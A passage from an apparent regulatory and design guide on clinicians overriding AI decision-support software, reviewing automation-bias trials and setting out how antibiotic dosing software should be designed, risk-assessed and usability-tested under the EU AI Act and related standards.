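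An AI system can also fail by missing an abnormality, which leaves the clinician with no alert to reject. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same images unaided. This study was also small and had an unusually high number of AI errors.

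### Wrong advice on written cases

Other experiments use vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how clinicians respond to a model with a systematic bias. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. They read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

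This experiment did measure the clinicians' accuracy without AI. Compared with this baseline, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023). On these figures, the gain from about five assessments with the standard model would offset the loss from two with the biased one.

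*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made participants much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were alone. According to the review, people defer to the software more when its output is harder to check.

Physicians also follow wrong advice when they think it comes from a person. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, and diagnostic accuracy suffered about equally. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose from software might therefore have accepted it from a senior colleague. Unlike a colleague, though, one faulty model can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

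### Trained doctors and faulty language-model advice

Language models explain their suggestions in fluent prose, which might make their errors harder to notice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

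Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional reference sources, or both. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians, who did not know which version each doctor had received, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

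Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly faulty advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice the average loss. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

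The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than none. It was also small, and half of the recommendations in the faulty set were wrong, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept. But the doctors were free to ignore the advice, so the result still matters for a law that relies on clinicians to override wrong outputs.

### Rejecting correct advice

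Dratsch and colleagues designed the mammography experiment to study clinicians accepting wrong outputs, but it also contains some evidence of clinicians overriding correct ones. When the suggested category was correct, the radiologists still chose a different one for about one image in five. Some of them may have chosen a neighbouring category, with little effect on care.

At realistic error rates, rejecting correct suggestions could cause more mistakes than trusting wrong ones. Suppose a system suggests the wrong category for 5 mammograms in 100, and very experienced radiologists behave as they did in the experiment. They would get about 3 of those 5 wrong, and about 17 of the other 95 wrong despite a correct suggestion. This calculation is crude, since radiologists might trust a more reliable system more, and they might have made more mistakes without it. But it is a reason not to assume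 that more overrides make patients safer.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) may show the same problem on a larger scale. As Sánchez recounts, the researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex vignettes with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

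So the physicians gained little from access to a tool that did much better than they did. Goh and colleagues suggested that some had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and that some had written poor prompts, in which case they may never have seen the right answer. The trial did not test either explanation. A later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement on patient-care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026).

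There is less evidence on clinicians rejecting correct AI outputs than on clinicians accepting wrong ones. This may be partly because of what researchers have chosen to study. They can easily plant an error and count how many clinicians follow it, but to study wrongful rejection they have to establish that the clinician saw the correct output, understood it and decided against it.

### Breast screening in real care

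The best evidence from real care comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

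With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez also reports that the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading.

The interval cancers are especially relevant to override. If radiologists had regularly missed cancers because the AI missed them, many of those cancers should have appeared later and raised the interval rate. There was no sign of this in the results. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and radiologists correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups.

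MASAI's results describe the whole screening process, not how often radiologists rejected wrong outputs, so they do not contradict the reader experiments. Radiologists may have made some errors by following the AI and avoided a larger number with its help. The three published analyses also did not assess breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

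AI also seems to help when only one radiologist reads each mammogram. In AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, radiologists using AI found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, with no significant change in how many women they called back. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), the meta-analysis that reports these figures, advises against combining AI-STREAM and MASAI into one estimate because the two studies addressed different questions.

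Outside imaging, the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for automation bias in doctors' notes. A statistical classifier performed close to chance at distinguishing notes from consultations with the chatbot's support from notes without it. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content, but doctors who barely looked at its output would have produced the same result. The analysis also did not examine how doctors responded to wrong outputs.

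### Do doctors lose the skill they need to override?

A doctor needs their own judgement to compare with an AI output before they can reject it as wrong. Regular use of AI could weaken that judgement. Researchers have studied this mainly in colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

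Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a prospective study in Norway with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

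| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The fall in adenoma detection in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, is large enough to worry about, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the cause is uncertain. Even with AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before the centres introduced it, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. One possible reason is a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

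In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) also considers differences between the patient groups a major concern. She notes that the study lacks data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude only that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

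In Norway, AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 endoscopists found polyps less often than at the beginning, five more often, and two were unchanged. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

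Pedersen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the results differed because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be only partly reassuring for override, because doctors have to reject wrong outputs while they are using AI regularly.

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists did not benefit from AI even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If so, this would be another case of doctors underusing correct outputs. Trials of such software have had better results overall, and Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this difference arose because the endoscopists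 in the comparison groups had become used to AI. Zhou replies that finding out would require checking the design of each trial.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

**Explanations** are the most common proposal, since a doctor who can see why the software suggests something should find errors more easily. The results are mixed. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not offset the harm from the biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

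The format of an AI's explanation may affect whether doctors reject wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) tested several formats with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. According to the trade article *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning lets a doctor find the step that doesn't fit the patient, whereas a list may look thorough but give the doctor nothing to check.

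Sánchez also argues that explanations computed by a separate program after the prediction only approximate how the model reached its output, and that a persuasive one may increase trust without helping the doctor tell a right output from a wrong one. For the antibiotic software, an explanation that the dose depends on weight and kidney function would be true even if the dose were wrong.

**Confidence displays** have done better in the one randomised trial that tested them against planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy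 rating with a coloured traffic light. Three other language models from different model families supplied the ratings.

The group with the display scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to substantial. The score covers correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, so the display did not simply make physicians distrust everything. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. The method also relies on the other models to detect the error. If they all make the same error about a drug, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation.

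Deciding before seeing the output gives doctors an independent judgement to compare with the software's. Sánchez recommends this for medical training but adds that nobody has evaluated its effect on diagnostic performance. Some experiments use this order. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan, and could change it after receiving AI advice. A study in which everyone decides first can't show whether doing so protects doctors from accepting wrong advice, because it has no comparison group that sees the output straight away.

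Training has the weakest support relative to how often people recommend it. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, 20 hours of AI training did not prevent a 14-point loss, though the trial had no untrained group and the loss might have been larger without training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) tested whether access to a language model helps trained doctors. All 60 physicians in that trial had been trained, so it can't show whether the training itself helps.

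### What the results mean for a law that relies on override

The experiments do not support a general assumption that doctors will catch most wrong outputs. The manufacturer of the antibiotic software assumed in its risk file that doctors would catch nine in ten, and no group in these experiments came close to that rate. The manufacturer needs evidence from its own users and can't simply adopt the mammography figures, because a doctor checking a dose has different information and faces different time pressure from one reading a mammogram.

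It is uncertain whether doctors are better or worse at rejecting wrong AI outputs in real care than in simulations. On a ward, they can examine the patient, ask a colleague and order another test, and a mistake has real consequences. But they are often in a hurry, and AI errors are rarer than in simulations, so they have less reason to expect one. Doctors may well be least prepared to notice rare errors, which would weaken a manufacturer's argument for ignoring the experiments because their error rates are artificial.

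The trial in Pakistan also strengthens the doubts about the AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias. Awareness may reduce this bias, but the trials so far do not show by how much.

AI's success in breast screening suggests that patients can benefit even if clinicians do not override every wrong output. But in the MASAI trial, two radiologists read the high-risk examinations, and the researchers followed the women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. A hospital that relies on one busy doctor to sign off on its dosing software's recommendations lacks both protections.

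Letting doctors override AI outputs also does little to address faults that only become visible across many patients. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor could dismiss a false alert but saw too few patients to know how often the model was wrong. Finding that out requires comparing the model's outputs with what happened to the patients.

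## How should the software be designed and tested for override?

Decision-support software should leave a patient's treatment unchanged until a clinician acts, and it should make a suggestion as easy to reject as to accept. It should also show the clinician enough information to notice when a suggestion is wrong. The manufacturer has to test whether clinicians notice wrong suggestions as well as whether they can reject them, because a doctor who can easily change a dose may still approve the wrong one. The AI Act does not yet have a finished standard on human oversight, but two existing standards, one on risk management and one on usability, cover much of this design and testing.

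Manufacturers have little reason to wait until August 2028 to design to the AI Act's oversight requirements. *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, recommends doing so now because oversight will probably remain a core principle even if the legislation changes.

### One suggestion and its states

In the earlier case of the outdated creatinine value, the software suggests 750 mg but the right dose is now 500 mg. The table shows one way to handle the suggestion if the patient is currently on 600 mg every 12 hours.

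| State | What the doctor sees | What the software records | What reaches the prescribing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 750 mg, next to the current 600 mg, the creatinine value and its age | The suggestion, its inputs, the model version and the time | Nothing |
| Accepted | A draft order for 750 mg, waiting for a signature | Who accepted it and when | 750 mg, once the doctor signs |
| Changed | A draft order for 500 mg, with the suggested dose still visible | Both doses, and a reason if the doctor gives one | 500 mg, once the doctor signs |
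| Rejected | A note that the 600 mg order continues | Who rejected it and when, and any reason | Nothing |
| Expired | A note that the suggestion is out of date, and why | The time and cause of expiry | Nothing, and any unsigned draft disappears |
| Reversed | Whether the pharmacy or ward has confirmed the cancellation, and how much drug the patient has received | Who cancelled, when, and the amount given | A request to cancel the signed order |

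If the doctor rejects the suggested 750 mg, this patient stays on 600 mg, which is also too much. The doctor should therefore be able to enter 500 mg on the same screen, not just dismiss the suggestion.

When a doctor accepts a suggestion, the software should only create a draft order. Doctors are often interrupted, and twenty minutes may pass before they sign. If a new creatinine result arrives before then, the software should withdraw the draft and explain why, since the doctor accepted a dose calculated from older data. If the result arrives after the doctor has signed, the software should leave the order in place and only point out that the new value suggests a lower dose.

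When the doctor types 500 mg, the software can recalculate the predicted concentration for that dose. Doctors sometimes override correct suggestions, and the recalculation lets them check their own figure.

The software should not show a rejected suggestion again until the data change. If the suggestion reappears every time the doctor opens the patient's file, someone will eventually accept it to get rid of it. The software should log expired suggestions separately from rejected ones, because doctors may not have seen them. If it logs them as rejections, the manufacturer may later conclude that doctors disagreed with doses they never looked at.

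The record should allow someone to reconstruct what was on the screen. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a community post on the Commission's Futurium platform, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a high-confidence recommendation. Six months later, the organisation should be able to show what the clinician saw, which confidence score the system displayed and which model version produced it. An entry that reads "750 mg rejected" would be of little help. A draft European standard on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026.

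### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

If nobody responds to a suggestion, the existing order should continue. However, a patient who arrives with sepsis and has no antibiotic order yet will get no antibiotic if the suggestion goes unanswered. In that case, the software or the prescribing system should remind staff that the order is missing, whether or not anyone agrees with the suggested 750 mg dose.

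A manufacturer can check part of the design by counting clicks. If accepting the suggested dose takes one click and prescribing another takes six, the design favours acceptance. The two options should be similar in size and equally easy to reach, and pressing Enter should not accept the dose by default. Whether the dose field should already contain the suggested 750 mg is less clear. An empty field makes the doctor think of a number, but it also makes typing errors more likely, and an extra zero can be worse than a mediocre suggestion. A reasonable compromise is to offer the suggested dose, the current dose and an empty field side by side, with none selected.

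A doctor should not need a senior colleague's approval merely to disregard a suggestion. At three in the morning the senior doctor may be asleep or in theatre, and a junior doctor who wants to reject the suggested 750 mg would have a strong incentive to sign it anyway. Hospitals that want a second opinion on unusual doses can require one for any dose above a certain limit, whether a doctor or the software proposed it.

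A manufacturer that knows why doctors reject suggestions can find faults in its model. But if only the doctor who overrides has to write an explanation, overriding takes more work than accepting, and doctors soon type just a full stop to get past a compulsory text box. A short list of reasons that the doctor can skip would probably give better data. The options might include "kidney function is changing", "I have other information about the patient" and "the dose looks wrong". The manufacturer can ask for more detail later, when the doctor has time.

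Doctors also need information to check the suggested dose against. The screen could show "creatinine 95 µmol/L, measured at 07:10, 10 hours ago" beside the suggestion, along with the previous values. It could also show the predicted concentration before the next dose as a range, such as 12 to 19 mg/L. This range can mislead because the model treats the morning's creatinine as current, so the range may look just as narrow when the kidneys are failing. The screen therefore has to show the age of the creatinine value separately.

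The manufacturer must also choose how the software responds when its confidence is low. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations*, an article on US guidance by the consultancy Emergo by UL, suggests showing confidence levels and requiring users to "check the AI's work" when confidence falls below a threshold. In the dosing software, the accept button could stay inactive until the doctor has opened the laboratory results. If this happened for every second patient, doctors would open and close the results without reading them, so the manufacturer should lock the button this way only for the few suggestions where the model's confidence is clearly low.

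The manufacturer could also design the software not to recommend a single dose. Chakraborty and Setty's *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes AI that predicts an outcome from AI that recommends a next step or makes the decision. Dosing software that only predicts would show the expected concentration for 500, 600 and 750 mg and leave the choice to the doctor, who would then have no single answer to accept out of habit. But all three predictions would be wrong if the creatinine value was out of date, and the doctor would have more work to do. This design might be safer than a recommendation, but the manufacturer would have to test that.

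Finally, the ward has to be able to work without the software. Doctors need the ordinary order form and a current dosing table. If they prescribed by hand for six hours, the software will have no record of those doses after a restart. It should make no suggestions for the patients concerned until it has read the doses from the prescribing system or someone has entered them.

### Cancelling an order does not remove the drug

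Once the doctor has signed the order for 750 mg, the software can no longer reverse the decision alone. It can send a cancellation to the prescribing system, which must pass it to the pharmacy and the ward. Until they confirm it, the screen should read "cancellation requested". If it reads "cancelled" while a nurse is connecting the bag, the doctor has no reason to call the ward. A request that nobody confirms within a few minutes should trigger an alert. If the infusion has already started, calling the ward is likely to be faster than any software.

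If the nurse stops a one-hour infusion of 750 mg after 20 minutes, the patient has received 250 mg, assuming the pump ran at a constant rate. The software must count those 250 mg when it calculates the next dose. If it treats the cancelled order as a dose never given, it will underestimate how much drug is in the blood, and its next suggestion may also be too high.

Once the patient has received the full dose, clinicians can change only later doses. How long the excess lasts depends on the patient's kidneys. If the body removes half of the drug every 6 hours, a quarter is left after 12 hours. If failing kidneys double that time, half is left at 12 hours, when the next dose is due. The useful actions are then clinical, such as measuring the drug's concentration early and delaying the next dose. The software can support them by showing how much of the drug the patient received and when.

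For these reasons, a button labelled "undo" would be a poor choice. "Cancel remaining doses" tells the doctor what will actually happen.

### Hard stops and how to get past them

A hard stop blocks an order, unlike an ordinary warning, which the doctor can click through. Hard stops limit the doctor's power to override, but some are easy to justify. For example, a doctor might reject the software's suggestion of 750 mg and type 5,000 mg instead of the intended 500 mg. If that dose could kill any patient, a warning offers weak protection because the doctor might dismiss it by reflex.

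The limit should come from a source other than the model, such as the drug's approved product information or the hospital's dosing rules, and it should be well above any dose a patient could plausibly need. A limit on how far the doctor may depart from the suggestion would be much harder to justify. If the software blocked every dose more than 20% below its suggestion, nobody could enter less than 600 mg for this patient, and the software's mistake would prevent the doctor from entering the correct dose of 500 mg.

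The software should at most warn about low doses. A doctor may need to stop the antibiotic because of an allergic reaction, and a program that enforced a minimum dose would be dangerous.

Every hard stop also needs a way for the doctor to proceed. The dose field should stay open so that the doctor can correct a typing error without starting again. For the rare patient who really needs an extreme dose, a pharmacist or second doctor could confirm the order, which is a reasonable requirement because the dose is exceptional. There also has to be an emergency route when nobody is available to confirm, such as a phone order under the hospital's usual procedure with a review afterwards. The stop should block only that order, so that the current treatment continues and the doctor can still prescribe other drugs. This is a much narrower restriction than in the joint FAQ's surgical example, where the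 software may keep the surgeon out of part of an operation.

The same limit should apply to the software. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, advises manufacturers to build in constraints that the system cannot override. A dosing program should not be able to suggest 5,000 mg, whatever its model predicts.

### Override in the risk file

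ISO 14971 is the international standard on risk management for medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. For each hazard, the manufacturer works out the sequence of events that could expose a patient to it, estimates the risk, and decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it set in advance. The standard doesn't prescribe an acceptable level of risk. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer adds controls and verifies that they are in the product and that they work. It must also check whether the controls create new risks.

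An entry for the outdated creatinine value might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A suggested dose that is too high |
| Sequence of events | Creatinine rises after the morning test, the software uses the old value, and a doctor signs for 750 mg |
| Hazardous situation | A patient who needs 500 mg receives 750 mg |
| Harm | Permanent kidney damage |
| Controls | No suggestion if the creatinine value is over 12 hours old; a dose field the doctor can edit; a warning when creatinine is rising |
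| Proof that the controls are in place | Software tests, including one that a typed 500 mg arrives as 500 mg |
| Proof that they work | A usability test with wrong doses |
| New risk | A doctor replaces a correct 750 mg with 500 mg and the infection persists |

A manufacturer can cut its estimated risk to a tenth just by assuming that doctors catch nine in ten of the errors its software lets through. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 suggested doses are too high for this reason, and that one in 20 patients who receive such a dose suffers lasting kidney damage. Without any controls, 5 patients would be injured per 10,000 suggestions. The 12-hour limit blocks 80 of the wrong suggestions and leaves 20. If doctors catch none of those, one patient is injured. If they catch half, the estimate falls to 0.5, and if they catch nine in ten, it falls to 0.1.

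The 12-hour limit also weakens that assumption, because it removes the errors that are easiest to see. Anyone who looks at the time can spot a value from yesterday. In the remaining 20 cases, the creatinine value is recent and looks normal, but the patient's kidney function has worsened since the test. Doctors will probably catch fewer of these. If the manufacturer measured how often doctors catch errors before it added the limit, it should measure again.

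### A usability test with wrong doses

Under IEC 62366-1, the corresponding standard on usability engineering, the manufacturer describes the users and their working environment, and identifies the situations in which a mistake at the screen could lead to harm. In formative evaluation, the manufacturer tries out early versions of the interface with users while it can still change the design. In the summative evaluation at the end, it checks the finished interface in the situations that matter most for safety. The standard does not set a number of participants or a pass rate.

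The description of the environment matters a great deal for override. Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a questionnaire from the European and German associations of notified bodies, mentions stress, shift work and frequently changing colleagues. If the manufacturer lists these conditions but tests the software in a quiet meeting room, the test provides little evidence of how clinicians will use it on the ward.

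For the antibiotic software, the test could have two parts. In the first, the test leader asks 30 hospital doctors to reject a suggestion, prescribe 500 mg instead of 750 mg, and cancel a signed order. Every doctor should manage all three without help. Success would show that the controls work, but not that doctors would use them unprompted, because the test leader told them what to do.

In the second part, the same doctors each prescribe for 20 simulated patients in an hour, with phone calls and other interruptions. The software suggests a correct dose for 16 patients and a wrong one for four. Two of the wrong doses are too high because kidney function has changed, one is too low, and one is based on a wrongly entered body weight. Nobody tells the doctors how many suggestions are wrong. Before the test, three specialists from outside the company agree on the range of acceptable doses for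 each patient. Another 30 doctors prescribe for the same patients without suggestions, which shows how many errors doctors would make anyway. Afterwards, the test leader asks the doctors who signed a wrong dose what they had looked at, so that the manufacturer can tell whether the creatinine value was hidden or the doctor saw it and ignored it.

The pass criterion should come from the risk file. If the file's risk estimates are based on doctors catching half of the wrong doses, the test has to show that they catch at least half. Thirty doctors who each see four wrong suggestions have 120 chances to catch an error. If they catch 72, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 69%, so the software would just pass. A screen that made doctors distrust every suggestion could also pass, so a second criterion should cover the 480 correct suggestions. It could require, for example, that doctors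 change no more than 5% of them to an unacceptable dose.

This criterion has several weaknesses:

- The interval treats the 120 results as independent, but each doctor contributes four of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.
- An average of 60% could mean that most doctors catch some errors, or that 18 catch all of them and 12 catch none. Patients of those 12 doctors would have no protection.
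- The manufacturer chooses the errors and can choose easy ones. It should take them from faults that the model actually made during development.
- One suggestion in five is wrong, compared with perhaps one in a hundred on the ward, and doctors who meet an error early in the test will look harder for the next.

The last weakness is hard to remove. At a realistic rate of one error in a hundred patients, each doctor would need 20 hours at the same pace to work through 400 patients and see four errors. The manufacturer can place the errors late in the session, after a long run of correct suggestions, but it can't reproduce months of routine use. It should treat the result as an optimistic estimate and check it against data from hospitals after the sale.

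*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why ordinary compliance checks are a poor way to establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can easily confirm that an override button exists, but whether people use it well depends on the users, the task and the workplace. The US guidance described by Emergo by UL emphasises testing the clinician and the AI together. For a sepsis alert, for example, the manufacturer should assess whether clinicians understand what triggered it.

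A guide in NEJM AI by Mathias, Schmitt, Gilbert and colleagues, which TU Dresden (2026) announced in March, may offer more specific help. According to EKFZ for Digital Health, the university's digital health centre, the guide identifies seven risks in how people interact with AI devices and finds that current approval requirements only partly address many such risks. Its recommendations are meant to fit into documents that manufacturers already produce. The researchers still plan to test them on actual devices.

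### The draft European standard on human oversight

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are still drafting a standard for Article 14. In February 2026, VDE described one planned standard that would cover human oversight, logging and transparency. By July the committee had split that draft into three, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed all of them as under development. DIN, the German standards institute, published the part on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, for comment on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The comment period ended on 7 October, and CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result.

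The draft has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and another for bringing the system to a safe state. If the final version keeps this structure, manufacturers will probably have to address each function and will find it harder to argue that a stop button covers them all. DIN's table of contents also lists the time available for a human reaction, overload of the people in charge, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. For the antibiotic software, assessing reaction time would mean comparing how long a doctor needs to notice a wrong dose with how soon the infusion starts.

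One clause concerns testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. Testing could partly answer the criticism that awareness is not enough. However, the clauses on awareness and testing fit on a single page, so they are unlikely to give manufacturers a detailed test protocol.

The standard is also unlikely to settle medical questions. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which gives the scope of the British version, describes the document as "not specific to any particular sector", so the same clauses would apply to software that screens job applicants and software that suggests antibiotic doses. Manufacturers will still have to define a safe state on a hospital ward through their work under ISO 14971 and IEC 62366-1. The AI Act's risk management requirements will have a separate standard, and the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out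 for comment in May. Until it is final, manufacturers can't be sure how much it will add to an existing ISO 14971 file.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the comment stage ends positively. Comments from that stage would then wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. When they adopted it, human oversight was still part of the combined draft. If the measure also applies to the new part 3, a serious flaw that a hospital doctor finds in the override clause this autumn might not be corrected until the second edition.

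A finished standard gives manufacturers a legal presumption that they meet the requirements it covers only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the two organisations approved the first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, in June and expected the reference to be published later in 2026.

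In the meantime, manufacturers can use the draft as a checklist, but following it does not prove legal compliance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers its *Human Oversight Guideline* (2025) as practical advice until the standards are ready. ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight, was also still in development in July.

### What notified bodies ask to see

The questionnaire from Team-NB and IG-NB is the best public indication of what a reviewer will ask about an AI device. The questions that bear directly on override cover whether the manufacturer assesses "whether users blindly trust the product or check the results", whether it has set operational limits, such as dose limits, and how it keeps the software within them. They also cover what the screen shows when the inputs are invalid, whether the user needs to see how good an output is, what happens when the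 system is unavailable, and use errors that arise because users misunderstand the software's explanation.

None of the questions is specifically about an override function. The questionnaire deliberately covers the manufacturer's processes, sets no specific requirements for products, and is not presented as mandatory. It cites the usability standard as a whole for the question on blind trust, but particular clauses for the next question, on whether users understand the results. It gives no numerical limit for blind trust. A manufacturer could answer with the test described above or with a short interview in which five doctors say they always check, and the reviewer has to decide whether the evidence is enough.

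Notified bodies do not currently consider a device certifiable if its model keeps learning in use, unless the manufacturer ensures that the device operates safely within validated limits. This caution is justified because doctors are sometimes wrong when they override, and the model would learn their mistakes too. A manufacturer that wants its model to learn from doctors' overrides on the ward can collect them, examine them and release a new version.

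The associations also ask about predictions that change the outcome they predict. In dosing, this can hide errors. If doctors correct every dangerous dose, the patients do well, and a manufacturer that looks only at patient outcomes will think its software is safer than it is. The manufacturer needs to compare the suggested doses with the ones doctors gave.

The questionnaire predates most of the work on Article 14 and leaves out the AI Act's specific requirements, which the associations plan to add in a comprehensive revision. Team-NB (2026) still listed version 1.1 as active on 30 June 2026. According to VDE, the AI Act will require the technical documentation to include an assessment of the human oversight measures. A manufacturer that has linked each risk in its file to a design requirement, a software test and a usability result will already have most of what it needs for that assessment.

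How the manufacturer presents this evidence can affect how long the review takes. Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026) is 92 pages long, and DQS's *Improving MDR Technical Documentation* warns that incomplete or inconsistent files lead to extra questions and avoidable delays. A manufacturer can easily be inconsistent about override. For example, its risk file may state that doctors catch half of the wrong doses, while its usability report shows only that all 30 doctors found the right button.

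Reviewers may also need time to adjust. In a position paper on the AI omnibus, BSI, which itself works in certification, points out that AI Act assessments cover areas, such as human oversight and AI logs, that notified bodies' existing designations do not fully address. A reviewer who knows infusion pumps well may never have judged a test for automation bias. Until reviewers have more experience, it would help for a manufacturer to discuss the planned errors and the pass criterion with its notified body before recruiting the doctors, as far as the notified body can do so without acting as a consultant.

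## What should the instructions for use say about override?

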